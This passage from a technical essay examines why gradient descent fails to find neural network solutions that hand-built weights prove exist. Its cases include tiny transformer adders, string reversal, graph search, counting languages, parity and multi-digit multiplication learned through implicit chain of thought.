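The ratio between the two parameter counts depends on the choice of baseline. Zarechnev compares the 57 parameters with hand-coded adders of 36 to 40 and gets a ratio of 1.43. The ratio is 5.7 against the 10-parameter adder and more than 11 against the five-parameter adder that an AI agent designed.

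The networks in the table differ in width and position encoding, and some also differ in number format. The 36-parameter adder writes the highest digit first, while Zarechnev's network reads and writes numbers from the last digit, so carries run in the same direction as the output. Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition* describes a separate contest for trained adders only, and its example puts the highest digit first. The results would be easier to compare if all the networks used the same format.

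Parameter counts also depend on AdderBoard's rules, which count a number once however many times the network uses it. Zarechnev's network uses one matrix of ten numbers for three purposes, and the matrix counts as ten parameters. An earlier version had 74 parameters, including four that set its position encoding. Fixing those four at standard values helped bring the count to 67, because the rules exempt fixed position encodings. Among the hand-coded networks, the nine-parameter *TinyAdder* stretches the rules, as its author admits.

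The 57-parameter adder does not mark the limit of training either. The contest grew out of an experiment in which two AI coding agents trained adders with 6,080 and 1,644 parameters, and the smallest trained entry is now about a hundred times smaller than the first of these. People and coding agents achieved much of this reduction by inspecting trained networks and changing the architecture accordingly. Some changes worked only at certain sizes. Zarechnev found that using the same normalisation weights throughout the network cut accuracy to 61.5% at width 6 but did no harm at width 5. A failed attempt to train a smaller adder may therefore be weak evidence that the next attempt will fail.

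To measure the gap directly, someone would have to train the 10-parameter architecture from random weights with many seeds. The leaderboard has no trained entry of that size. Its figures show only that hand-written adders have so far been much smaller than trained ones.

Zarechnev's training runs give clearer evidence on a related point, that the data can decide whether training reaches a solution. Long carries are rare in random sums, so Zarechnev added extra examples of them early in training and phased them out later. Zarechnev first used a setting of 0.3 for the share of these examples, and the program removed them once accuracy on individual digits passed 90%. About 1 in 10 seeds succeeded with a 75-parameter network. At high settings, the same rule caused a cycle in which the program removed the examples, accuracy fell, the program restored them, and accuracy rose until they were removed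 again. Zarechnev therefore combined a setting of 0.8 with a fixed schedule for phasing the examples out, and all 3 seeds succeeded with a 74-parameter network.

If the success rate were still 10%, three successes in a row would happen one time in a thousand, so the improvement is probably real. Zarechnev's summary gives a figure of 100% of seeds, which suggests that training now always succeeds. That is less certain, because a true success rate of 40% would still produce three out of three about one time in sixteen. The share of carries, the schedule and the network also all changed together, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of any of them.

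Stopping too early can make a solution look unreachable. In a typical run, the share of sums with every digit right stays near zero for the first 20,000 steps, then jumps above 90% within a few thousand more. Researchers call such a late jump grokking. In the 57-parameter network, the jump came at step 44,000 of 60,000, so someone who stopped at 40,000 would have recorded a failure. Zarechnev names one seed that works for this network but gives no success rate.

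### Reversing a string with part of the answer in place

*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) uses the fourth step of the test, starting from partly constructed weights. It restricts transformers so that every trained network can be converted exactly into a Python program. Each attention head reads one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value. A matching table gives the key value to look for with each query value. Training adjusts probabilities over these choices and gradually concentrates them until a single program remains.

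One of their tasks is to reverse a string, which a network with two layers and one attention head per layer can do in three steps. The first head finds the marker at the end of the string and copies its position, which gives the length. The feed-forward part subtracts the current position from the length. The second head fetches the symbol at the resulting position.

On strings of up to eight symbols, a larger network with three layers and eight heads per layer learned the task with 99.8% accuracy. Friedman and colleagues then doubled the maximum length and the number of different symbols to sixteen and trained the two-layer network. From random weights it got only about 24% of the symbols right. They went on to preset most of the solution and leave one part random at a time, with three seeds for each case:

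| Part left random | Symbols correct in each of three runs (%) |
|---|---|
| Everything | 23.2, 23.6, 24.1 |
| None of the parts below | 99.9, 99.9, 80.8 |
| What the feed-forward part reads | 95.1, 94.1, 95.3 |
| First head's matching table | 99.1, 83.9, 78.2 |
| What the first head reads | 35.5, 44.1, 41.8 |
| Second head's matching table | 37.9, 40.3, 18.5 |
| What the second head reads | 17.1, 13.7, 20.2 |

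The inner weights of the feed-forward part and the output weights started at random values in every run, and training set them with little difficulty. Once the heads were in place, the network learned the subtraction by itself, and it mostly succeeded even when it also had to learn which variables to subtract.

The attention heads were harder to learn. Friedman and colleagues conclude that training fails if even one of the four attention components is random. Their results support this for three of the components, where no run got more than 44.1% right. The evidence is less clear for the fourth, the first head's matching table, because one run without it reached 99.1%. One of the runs with all these parts in place got only 80.8%, so three seeds are too few to tell how much the table matters.

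The network did worse when only the second head's reading was left random than when everything was. Perhaps a wholly random network finds rough shortcuts that the preset parts prevent. A partial construction can help or hinder training, so a failure in the fourth step does not prove that the remaining part is always hard to learn.

This procedure missed an existing solution in all three runs, but that doesn't show that ordinary transformers would miss it. Training the restricted networks involves searching over discrete programs, and ordinary transformers outperformed them on most of the tasks in the study.

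### Graph algorithms, and a construction that is missing

On larger graphs, Saldyt and Kambhampati's graph networks scored 94.8% for breadth-first search and 11.8% for depth-first search. They describe this difference as a gap between what networks can express and what training can find. But they did not compile a solution for depth-first search, so this architecture may be unable to express one that works on larger graphs.

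Their control experiments narrow the explanation but do not complete it. The networks normally train on each algorithm's answers and on records of its intermediate states, which are longer and more complicated for depth-first search. Saldyt and Kambhampati therefore lengthened the records for breadth-first search by making it visit one neighbour at a time, and accuracy was still 92.9%. They also simplified the records for depth-first search, and accuracy was still only 11.7%. Without any records, accuracy was 98.7% for breadth-first search and 16.5% for depth-first search. Depth-first search is evidently harder for these networks, and the length and detail of the records do not explain why.

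The comparison is imperfect even for breadth-first search, because the compiled network uses an extra matrix that the trained networks averaging 94.8% did not have. The matrix holds one number for each pair of nodes, which fixes the size of the graph, so the compiled network can't run on larger ones. Saldyt and Kambhampati regard the matrix as a convenience that a different construction could avoid, but they did not compile a version without it.

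Their cleanest evidence comes from much smaller networks. They showed that about 500 parameters are enough for either breadth-first search or the Bellman–Ford shortest-path algorithm, then trained networks of that size with 1,024 seeds. With the same architectural changes as in the compiled versions, breadth-first search averaged 93.3%, with a best run of 99.3%, and Bellman–Ford averaged 74.4%, with a best run of 88.8%. The compiled network computes Bellman–Ford exactly, so training missed a solution that the architecture can represent, and with that many seeds, bad luck is an unlikely explanation. Without the architectural changes, Bellman–Ford averaged only 39.0%, so comparing the unmodified trained network with the compiled one would have greatly overstated the gap.

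### Training onwards from a perfect solution

Work on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, provides an early example of the test's last step. In *On the paradox of learning to reason from data* (2022), Honghua Zhang and colleagues built a logical reasoning algorithm into the weights of a transformer. Saldyt and Kambhampati recount that those weights were highly unstable and that further training moved them away from the correct solution.

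Saldyt and Kambhampati found similar behaviour in their own compiled networks. These started with weights that gave 100% accuracy, but after further training the average fell to about 81% in one set of runs and 82% in another. Results varied widely with the order of the training data. The standard deviation was about 15 percentage points, and the best runs stayed at 100%. Finding these weights is therefore only part of the difficulty, because further training often fails to keep them.

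This is plausible because the compiled networks identify each node by a single number, with the values spread evenly between 0 and 1. In a graph of 16 nodes, neighbouring values are 1/16 apart, so an error of a little over 0.03 is enough to pick out the wrong node. Trained networks usually spread information over many numbers. Plots of the loss were also flatter around the trained solutions than around the compiled ones, so small changes in the trained weights raised the loss less.

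The drift is evidence against one setting of the weights rather than the algorithm itself. Another network could carry out the same search with its information spread over more numbers, and might keep its accuracy under the same training. The regression layer shows that a construction need not be fragile. With the best learning rate, its weights are at a global minimum of the average loss, so the average gradient is zero.

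## Finding out why training misses a solution that exists

Further training leaves the regression layer's weights in place because they already minimise the average loss, but many correct solutions don't minimise it. A network can get every answer right and still have a higher training loss than one that makes mistakes, and then gradient descent leads away from the correct weights. Sometimes the correct weights minimise the loss, but the region around them is so small or so steep that training rarely finds it. The gradient may also lose information as it passes back through the network. These causes can occur together, and there are others, such as the local optimum in which models learning multiplication get stuck.

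### Correct weights that do not minimise the loss

If we can construct weights that implement the solution, we can compare the training objective at those weights with its value at the trained weights. Training failed to find the solution if the constructed weights have the lower value. If they have the higher value, a better optimiser would not help, because it would reach the wrong network more reliably.

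*Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) made this comparison for the language $a^nb^n$, whose strings have some number of a's followed by the same number of b's (ab, aabb, aaabbb). The network reads one symbol at a time and gives probabilities for the next. The strings came from a random process that adds another a and b with probability 0.7 and stops with probability 0.3. While the network is reading a's, the best prediction it can make is 0.7 for another a and 0.3 for a b. After the first b, it can predict the rest of the string with certainty, but only if it has counted the a's.

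The architecture was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent network that updates a memory vector $c$ at each step:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t.$$

The gates $f_t$ and $i_t$, which lie between 0 and 1, set how much old memory to keep and how much of the new vector $g_t$ to add. The hand-built network has three memory entries and holds both gates near 1. One entry of $g_t$ is +1 for an a and −1 for a b, so the corresponding memory entry counts the unmatched a's. A gate can approach 1 but never reach it, so the construction uses weights of 127 and 254 to bring the gates close enough to 1 that the count does not decay. The network was correct on every string up to $n = 1{,}500$.

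Lan and colleagues then trained the same architecture 3,360 times, varying the seed, the starting weights, the amount of data and the methods for preventing overfitting. These methods included dropout, which switches off random units during training, and early stopping, which ends training once the loss on held-out strings stops improving. The network with the lowest held-out loss got 77.3% of the predictable symbols right. It handled every string up to $n=72$, although the longest training string had $n=21$. At $n=73$, its counter had lost enough of its value that the network accepted a string with one b too few.

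All the objectives they compared have the form

$$L(\theta) = \mathrm{CE}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta).$$

CE is the cross-entropy, the average of $-\log$ of the probability the network gives each correct next symbol. $R$ is a penalty on the weights, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The L1 penalty is $\sum|w|$ and the L2 penalty is $\sum w^2$. The table gives the lowest value that Lan and colleagues found at or near each network.

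| Objective | Hand-built | Best trained | Best trained without early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | 0.358 | 0.358 | 0.357 |
| With L1, $\lambda=0.1$ | 250 | 16.7 | 18.5 |
| With L2, $\lambda=0.1$ | 37,200 | 42.3 | 58.0 |
| With description length | 3,920 | 5,880 | 5,870 |

With no penalty, the network in the last column has a slightly lower loss than the perfect one, but its accuracy is only 65%. Its loss is lower because it fits chance deviations in the training sample, which any finite sample has. Suppose the next symbol is a b with probability 0.30, but by chance it is a b in 32% of the sampled cases. On that sample, a network that outputs the true probability has an average loss of 0.6278, and one that outputs 0.32 has a loss of 0.6269. Early stopping can interrupt this fitting, and dropout can disturb it, but neither changes which weights have the lowest loss. The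 regression experiments avoided the problem by generating new sequences at every step.

The L1 and L2 penalties make the problem worse, because the hand-built network has large weights. Lan and colleagues also evaluated the objective on a grid of points in a plane through the hand-built weights. With L1, the grid point with the lowest objective had perfect accuracy at $\lambda=0.1$, 96.2% at 0.5 and zero at 1. With L2, the lowest point's accuracy was 99.87% at all three strengths. These results depend partly on the construction, since its weights of 127 and 254 account for nearly all of its L1 penalty, and a perfect network with smaller weights would have a lower penalty. Lan and colleagues think it unlikely that a perfect network minimises the L1 or L2 objective, but they cannot rule it out.

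The last row of the table uses the principle of minimum description length, which prefers the network that gives the shortest total description of the weights and the data:

$$|H| + |D:H|, \qquad |D:H| = -\sum_t \log_2 q(\text{correct symbol at } t).$$

Here $|H|$ is the number of bits needed to write down the weights, and $q$ is the probability that the network gives. The code writes each weight as a fraction and records its sign, numerator and denominator. The fraction 2/5 takes 13 bits. The number 127 takes about 19 bits, while 0.127, written as 127/1000, takes about 37, although the L1 penalty on 127 is a thousand times larger. A small weight with many digits can store chance details of the sample, and this code uses many bits for such a weight.

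By this measure the hand-built network scores better than the trained one, and no point on the plane around it scored better still. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the plane is a two-dimensional slice through a space of about a hundred dimensions. The objective ranks these two networks correctly, but gradient descent cannot use it to find the better one, because the description length jumps as the weights change.

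Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, started with perfect recurrent networks for six languages and continued searching from there. To handle description length, they used a genetic algorithm, which changes networks at random and keeps the better ones. With no penalty, the loss on test strings from a small fragment of English with relative clauses ended 39.4% above the best possible value. It ended 21.0% above with an L2 penalty, 12.6% with L1 and 2.0% with description length, which also shrank the network's encoding from 870 bits to 414.

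Gradient descent had much weaker effects. Abudy and colleagues ran it on three of the languages. Without a penalty, the gap to the best possible loss grew by at most 0.2 percentage points. With L1 or L2, it grew by up to about 4 points, but they used a single, strong setting of $\lambda=1$. They conclude that every standard objective pushes networks away from perfect solutions, though the drift was only slight for gradient descent without a penalty.

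Changing the objective does not guarantee success either. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) gives transformers a description-length objective that works with gradient descent, and tests it on parity. The correct solution, compiled into weights with ALTA, had a much lower loss than any that training found from a random start.

### Correct weights that are rare or fragile

Parity is the best-studied case of a representable solution that transformers rarely learn, and most explanations start from sensitivity. Let $x^{\oplus i}$ be the string $x$ with symbol $i$ flipped. The average sensitivity of a function $f$ on strings of length $n$ is

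$$\mathrm{as}_n(f) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{x}\#\{i : f(x)\neq f(x^{\oplus i})\}.$$

On three bits, the count for each string is as follows:

| Strings | Flips that change parity | Flips that change the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 000 and 111 | 3 | 0 |
| The other six | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 3 | 1.5 |

For 110, flipping either 1 changes the majority, but flipping the 0 does not. On strings of $n$ bits, parity's average sensitivity is always $n$, while majority's grows like $\sqrt n$. At 101 bits, parity's average is 101 and majority's is about 8.

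Hahn and Rofin connect this to the loss surface. Because of Hahn's $1/n$ limit, flipping one symbol of a long string usually moves the network's vectors very little. For parity, that tiny movement has to reverse the answer, so something must magnify it. Large weights can do so, and so can layer normalisation when a vector's entries are almost equal, because it then divides by a spread close to zero. Hahn and Rofin prove that

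$$C\cdot \mathbb{E}\left[B(x)^2\right] \ge \frac{\mathrm{as}_n(f)}{\sqrt{n\log n}} - \frac{H}{n},$$

where $C$ grows with the size of the weights, $B$ measures the magnification by layer normalisation, and $H$ is the number of heads. For parity the right-hand side grows almost as fast as $\sqrt n$, so longer strings need larger weights or more magnification. For majority it stays bounded.

Magnification of this kind is fragile. It relies on a vector's entries being almost equal, and a small random change to the weights spreads them out. To measure the effect, Hahn and Rofin add a random change $\Delta$ of size $\rho$ to the weights and record how much the output $T$ moves:

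$$S_\rho = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{\lVert\Delta\rVert=\rho}\left[\left(T_{\theta+\Delta}(x)-T_\theta(x)\right)^2\right].$$

A large value means a sharp minimum, where small steps in most directions raise the loss a lot. They prove that, for outputs of ±1 and long enough inputs, this sharpness is at least about $\mathrm{as}_n(f)/n$, however small $\rho$ is. The bound tends to zero for majority, but for parity in a wide network it is close to 1, the squared error a network would get by outputting 0 for every string. A network very close to a perfect parity solution can therefore still fail on long strings, which helps to explain why transformers that fit short strings do not generalise to longer ones.

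Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 symbols, from ten random starts for each function and length. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity. For majority, the first bit and the mean, it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. Across 39 successful parity runs at length 25, the loss dropped suddenly at the same moment as the sharpness jumped.

These measurements exclude runs that did not converge, so they describe only the parity solutions that training found. The theory covers the shape of the loss surface but not the path that training takes across it, and its sharpness bound holds only in the limit of very long strings.

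Further evidence comes from random functions. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on part of a random function of ten bits and let them fill in the rest. The completed functions were less sensitive than the originals. New transformers trained on the completed functions reached flatter minima than those trained on the originals, as expected if training favours flat regions.

Sharp minima may not be the only obstacle. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) points to the feed-forward part, which has to approximate a function with high curvature because it swings up and down as the count of 1s rises. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies a different architecture, a tree of small tensors, in which parity has no misleading local minima among solutions of minimum norm. Learning can still be very slow, for example when every tensor entry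 starts at ½, so the absence of misleading local minima does not guarantee that training succeeds. Architecture also matters, since recurrent networks learn parity easily and generalise to longer strings.

#### Writing out intermediate steps

If sensitivity is the obstacle, reducing it should help. A transformer can write the running parity after each symbol, using

$$t_i = x_i \oplus t_{i-1}, \qquad t_0 = 0,$$

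where $\oplus$ is exclusive or. For 1011 it writes 1, 1, 0, 1, and the last digit is the answer. Each step depends on only two symbols, so its sensitivity is at most 2 whatever the length. Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer this way and found low sharpness even at lengths around 300.

The lower sensitivity may not explain all of the benefit, because the steps also give the network a target for every symbol instead of one for the whole string. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested what the steps must contain. On strings of up to 500 symbols, transformers succeeded when they wrote every running parity or only about one in three. Writing rows of dots instead of the steps helped much less, even when the rows were much longer than the input. Sensitivity would stay bounded even if the network wrote one step in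 ten, so the theory does not explain why the limit was about one in three.

Amiri and colleagues also proved that, with hard attention, the number of steps must grow in proportion to the length of the string. This isn't obvious, because every attention head can depend on the whole input. Their proof extends Hahn's hard-attention argument to the written steps. Fixing some of the input symbols determines every step, and if there are too few steps, many symbols remain free.

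#### Randomly drawn transformers

A transformer with random weights is very unlikely to compute parity on long strings. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* considers weights drawn at random from a bounded region, for a network with width $D$ and $L$ layers. With probability 1, at every sufficiently large length $N$, the network has at least

$$N^{\frac{D-1}{2L}-5}$$

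strings on which no single flip changes its answer. Parity has no such strings. The weights that compute it at every length therefore form a set of zero volume, even when layer normalisation omits the small constant $\epsilon$.

The paper calls such functions provably unlearnable, but its theorem is about weights drawn at random. Training does not draw weights at random, and it can reach a set of zero volume. For example, gradient descent on $(x-y)^2$ converges from anywhere in the plane to the line $x=y$, which has no area. The theorem also covers the function that returns the first bit of the string, because flipping that bit always changes the answer. Transformers trained on strings of 100 symbols learned this function perfectly.

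The theorem may also start to apply only at very long lengths. For a six-layer network of width 512, the formula gives about $N^{37.6}$ strings. This is more than the total number of strings, $2^N$, until $N$ reaches about 310, so the theorem cannot apply to such a network at shorter lengths.

There is some reason to expect the bias to survive training. The paper cites work linking how well a fitted network generalises to the volume of weights that agree with the target function. In the paper's experiments, networks trained on parity did not reach the right pattern of sensitivities. Training is therefore unlikely to find parity, though the proof does not rule it out.

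### A gradient that loses information

Even a flat, correct minimum is of little use if the gradient does not point towards it. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, argue that the last layer of a language model causes such a problem. This layer turns a vector $h$ with $D$ entries into scores $z$ for $V$ possible tokens, and training sends the gradient back through the same matrix:

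$$z = Wh, \qquad \nabla_h L = W^\top \nabla_z L.$$

The gradient for the scores has $V$ entries, but only $D$ numbers reach the rest of the network, and $V$ is usually much larger than $D$. Any part of the gradient that $W^\top$ maps to zero has no immediate effect on the earlier layers.

Godey and Artzi measured the lost part of the gradient in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3, and found that its norm, or length, is 95–99% of the whole gradient's. The lost and surviving parts are perpendicular, so the squares of their lengths add up to the square of the whole gradient's length. If the lost part is 95% as long as the whole gradient, the surviving part is 31% as long, not 5%.

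#### SpamLang

To show that this can prevent learning, Godey and Artzi invented SpamLang, a language in which every sequence repeats one randomly chosen symbol, so the network only has to repeat the symbol it has just read. A solution exists for any vocabulary, even with $D=2$. If each symbol $v$ has its own point $w_v on a circle of radius 1, and the network outputs $h=\alpha w_x$ after reading $x$, then the correct symbol's score is $\alpha$ and every other score is $\alpha$ times a cosine smaller than 1. As $\alpha$ grows, the probability of the correct symbol approaches 1.

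A transformer with $D = 576$ and 106 million non-embedding parameters, trained on 41 million tokens, learned small vocabularies at most learning rates. Training became harder as the vocabulary grew from 1,024 symbols to 131,072, until every learning rate tested failed. A sample from the model with 16,384 symbols repeated its first symbol correctly, but a sample from the model with 131,072 soon drifted to other symbols.

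Training clearly missed a representable solution, but the output layer may not be the reason. Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, points out that each sequence repeats one symbol 64 times. Godey and Artzi count about 300 occurrences of each symbol at the largest vocabulary, but these come from only

$$\frac{41{,}000{,}000}{64\times131{,}072}\approx 4.9$$

separate sequences per symbol. At the smallest vocabulary there are about 625. A larger vocabulary therefore means both a tighter output layer and far fewer independent examples.

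Murugan separated the two effects in a small model that had to learn an arbitrary pairing of symbols. Each symbol always occurred 128 times, but the model reached 100% accuracy when those occurrences came from 128 separate sequences and 26.6% when they came from two. This makes the shortage of examples a plausible explanation. The task differs somewhat from SpamLang, though, because a single rule, to copy the input, solves SpamLang, whereas an arbitrary pairing has to be learned symbol by symbol. Repeating the original experiment with a fixed number of sequences per symbol would be a more direct test.

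#### Separating the forward and backward effects

In their other main experiment, Godey and Artzi trained transformers with about two billion parameters, restricting the output matrix to ranks from 32 to 4,096. The rank is the number of independent directions the matrix can use. The rank-4,096 model reached the rank-32 model's final loss with about a sixteenth of the training tokens. A lower rank limits both the predictions the model can make and the gradient it receives, so this experiment doesn't show which limit slowed training.

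Murugan reduced the rank of the gradient passed back from the output layer, while keeping the predictions and the output layer's own updates unchanged. In a model with 2.26 million parameters, halving that rank raised the loss by 0.059. Halving the rank of the output matrix itself raised it by 0.180, so most of the harm came from limiting the model's predictions, not the gradient. Adding up to 3,840 output options that were never correct, which also increases $V$ relative to $D$, made no clear difference to the loss.

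The part of the gradient that does not reach $h$ still trains the output matrix, whose gradient is $\nabla_z L\,h^\top$. When Murugan removed that contribution in a smaller model, the loss rose by 0.625, more than in any other test on that model.

These models are about a thousand times smaller than Godey and Artzi's largest, so a bottleneck could still harm training at larger scales. Attempts to bypass the output layer have not helped so far. Godey and Artzi tried several changes to training, all of which slowed it down, and none of Murugan's extra gradient routes reliably beat well-tuned ordinary training. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) proposes a second route for both predictions and gradients. An improvement from that design would not show which of the two was responsible, since it too changes both at once.

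| Cause | Measurement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct weights do not minimise the objective | Compare the objective at the constructed and trained weights, then train onwards from the construction | Fresh data at each step, or a penalty on description length with a search that can use it |
| Correct weights are rare or fragile | Calculate how average sensitivity grows with length, and measure how far small random changes to the weights move the output | Train on written intermediate steps |
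| Gradient loses information at the output layer | Reduce the rank of the backward gradient alone, with the number of independent examples per symbol fixed | None established; a second gradient route is one proposal |

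## Multiplication: comparing a model that fails with one that succeeds

Hand-written weights showed that a solution exists for parity and addition, and a successfully trained network shows the same for long multiplication. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained the same small transformer architecture in two ways to multiply two four-digit numbers. It got under 1% of products right when trained directly on problems and answers, but all of them when trained with written intermediate steps that were gradually removed. The architecture can therefore represent a solution, and the successful network gives some idea of what the failed one lacks.

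### What each digit of a product depends on

Number the digits from the right, so that $a_0$ and $b_0$ are the units digits of the two factors. Each digit $c_k$ of the product comes from the partial products in its own column and the carry $r_{k-1}$ from the column to its right:

$$s_k=\sum_{i+j=k}a_ib_j,\qquad \hat c_k=s_k+r_{k-1},\qquad c_k=\hat c_k \bmod 10,\qquad r_k=\left\lfloor \hat c_k/10\right\rfloor.$$

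The first carry, $r_{-1}$, is zero. For 8,331 × 5,015 the calculation runs as follows:

| $k$ | Partial products $s_k$ | Carry in | Running sum $\hat c_k$ | Digit $c_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1×5 = 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 1×1 + 3×5 = 16 | 0 | 16 | 6 |
| 2 | 1×0 + 3×1 + 3×5 = 18 | 1 | 19 | 9 |
| 3 | 1×5 + 3×0 + 3×1 + 8×5 = 48 | 1 | 49 | 9 |
| 4 | 3×5 + 3×0 + 8×1 = 23 | 4 | 27 | 7 |
| 5 | 3×5 + 8×0 = 15 | 2 | 17 | 7 |
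| 6 | 8×5 = 40 | 1 | 41 | 1 |
| 7 | none | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The last column, read from the bottom up, gives 41,779,965. Carries make digit $k$ depend on every partial product with $i+j\le k$. The units digit depends on one product, $c_3$ on ten, and $c_6$ and $c_7$ on all sixteen. Bai and colleagues call this a long-range dependency. The running sum $\hat c_k$ condenses these products into one number, which determines both the digit and the next carry.

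The digits at the two ends of the answer are easier to compute than the count of products suggests, because they allow shortcuts that the middle digits don't. The units digit needs only one product, and the leading digits of the factors usually determine the top digit (8.3 × 5.0 is about 41, so the answer starts with 4).

### Training on steps that disappear

Bai and colleagues' network has two layers with four attention heads each and starts from random weights. It is the smallest they found for which the gradual method works. Both procedures used the same 80,800 problems, with every number written units digit first.

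With direct training, the network got about 81% of digits right, or about one and a half digits wrong per answer on average. Its accuracy on the training problems was also only about 1%, so it never fitted even those. Training for 60 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 13 made no difference.

The successful procedure builds on the practice of having a language model write intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before its answer. *Implicit* chain-of-thought training uses such steps during training but ends with a network that answers without them. An early version, in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), trained an extra network to predict the internal activations of a teacher that writes its steps. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, found something simpler that works better. They first train the network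 to write all the steps $z_1,\dots,z_m$ and then the answer $y$ to a problem $x$. Then they delete steps from the beginning, a few tokens at a time, and keep training. With $r$ tokens deleted, the loss is

$$-\log P_\theta\left(y,\,z_{r+1},\dots,z_m \mid x\right),$$

and once $r$ reaches $m$ only the answer is left. In Bai and colleagues' version, the steps for 8,331 × 5,015 are the products of the first number with each digit of the second, with running totals in brackets: 41,655 + 83,310 (124,965) + 0 (124,965) + 41,655,000. They deleted eight tokens per epoch, and after 13 epochs the network got all 1,000 test problems right with no written steps.

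Each deletion abruptly changes the loss, which can destabilise training. Deng and colleagues therefore reset the optimiser's running estimates at every deletion, and about 2% of the time they deleted a few more tokens than the schedule required, to prepare the network for the next stage. Results on seven-digit problems were worse when they left out either measure, deleted twice as fast, or deleted from the end. With the full method, GPT-2 Small, a language model with 117 million parameters, got 99% of nine-digit by nine-digit products right, compared with none when it was trained directly.

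*Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proves why this can work for a related task, computing the parity of a hidden subset of the input bits. Parity is computationally hard to learn directly from examples, but a simplified one-layer transformer first learns it with written steps, then keeps computing it as the steps are removed one by one. The method resembles starting from a partly constructed solution, except that training supplies the starting weights at each stage.

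Removing steps can make a model less accurate on inputs unlike its training data, at least on some tasks. When Tsilivis and colleagues trained transformers to track the state of simple machines, accuracy on inputs from a different distribution fell as they removed more steps. Bai and colleagues' model got its perfect score on test problems of the same kind as those in training, so the score does not rule out a similar weakness.

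### Reading the successful network

In the most direct test, Bai and colleagues changed one digit of a factor at random and measured how far the score of each output digit moved, using 1,000 samples for each pair of input and output digits. In the successful network, output digits responded to the input digits they depend on, but in the failed one, the middle output digits did not respond properly to the low digits of the factors. The test shows which inputs the failed network neglects, though the result partly restates the failure, since a network that used the right digits in the right way would get the answer right.

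They then looked for the running sum inside the networks. For each output digit from $c_2$ to $c_6$, they trained a linear probe to predict $\hat c_k$ from the second layer's activations, after attention and before the feed-forward part. The probes' errors were much smaller for the successful network. An accurate probe shows that the information is present at that point, but it doesn't show that later parts of the network use it.

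The attention maps suggest how the running sum gets there. Once digits of both factors are available, each first-layer head draws on one pair of digits, $a_i$ and $b_j$, and leaves the result in the residual stream at its own position. When the network predicts an output digit, the second-layer heads return to the positions that hold the pairs it needs. For $c_2$, they read these positions, among others:

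| Position read by the second layer | Digit pairs stored there by the first layer | Needed for |
|---|---|---|
| $b_0$ | $a_2$ and $b_0$ | The column's own sum |
| $b_2$ | $a_1$ and $b_1$; $a_0$ and $b_2$ | The column's own sum |
| $c_0$ | $a_1$ and $b_0$; $a_0$ and $b_1$ | The carry |

Bai and colleagues call this an attention tree and could trace one for every output digit. They are not sure where the network gets $a_0b_0$ for $c_2$, though this product affects the carry only slightly.

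The tree collects products column by column, whereas the steps in the training data go through the second number one digit at a time, as in school multiplication. Two layers could not carry out dozens of written steps in sequence, so gradually deleting these steps seems to have led the network to another algorithm for the same answers.

An attention head only averages, so it can't multiply the two digits. If it gives weight $\alpha$ to $a_i$ and the rest to $b_j$, its output is

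$$\alpha A_i+(1-\alpha)B_j,$$

where $A_i$ and $B_j$ are the vectors that the head's value and output matrices produce from the two digits. Plotted for all pairs, these outputs form ten clusters, one for each value of one digit, and inside each cluster the other digit repeats the same shape on a smaller scale. The sum therefore records which two digits met. Turning that record into a product requires something nonlinear, presumably the feed-forward part that follows.

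The shape comes from the way the network represents digits, which resembles the Fourier codes that other researchers have found in networks for modular addition. For a digit $n$ from 0 to 9, Bai and colleagues used six functions:

$$1,\quad \cos\tfrac{2\pi n}{10},\quad \sin\tfrac{2\pi n}{10},\quad \cos\tfrac{2\pi n}{5},\quad \sin\tfrac{2\pi n}{5},\quad (-1)^n.$$

The last function separates even digits from odd ones. The pair with period 5 places each group on a pentagon, with digits that differ by 5, such as 3 and 8, at matching corners. The two pentagons form a pentagonal prism, which appears in the final activations of the successful network but not in those of the failed one.

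The six functions account for a median of 99% of the variance in the final activations, 95% in the last feed-forward weights and 84% in the digit embeddings. They would account for about 56% on average if the ten numbers being fitted were random, so the figure for the final activations is strong evidence of a Fourier code, and the one for the embeddings is weaker evidence. The perfect fit that Bai and colleagues report after adding the remaining frequencies is not evidence of such a code, because the full set of functions can fit any ten numbers exactly.

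A code with a separate direction for parity (even or odd) might produce wrong digits that still have the right parity. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, found this pattern in Qwen3.5-2B, a small pretrained language model. Of its 3,542 wrong tens digits, 92.7% had the right parity, against 44.4% expected by chance. The effect was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent from the Llama and Gemma models they tested. They did not examine the internals of any of these models, so a Fourier code is only one possible explanation.

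### Where direct training stops

Under direct training, the network learns $c_0$, $c_1$ and $c_7$ quickly and $c_2$ later, but it never learns $c_3$ to $c_6$. Once it has learned the other digits, nearly all of the gradient comes from these middle digits, yet their loss stays flat.

Bai and colleagues conclude that the failing network is in a local optimum where it lacks the long-range dependencies it needs. The flat loss is consistent with a local optimum, but it would look much the same on a plateau or near a saddle point. The successful network has the same architecture and stores and retrieves intermediate information. *Why can't powerful LLMs learn multiplication?*, a University of Chicago news article about the study, must therefore be wrong to attribute the failure to the lack of "an architecture that lets it store and retrieve intermediate information".

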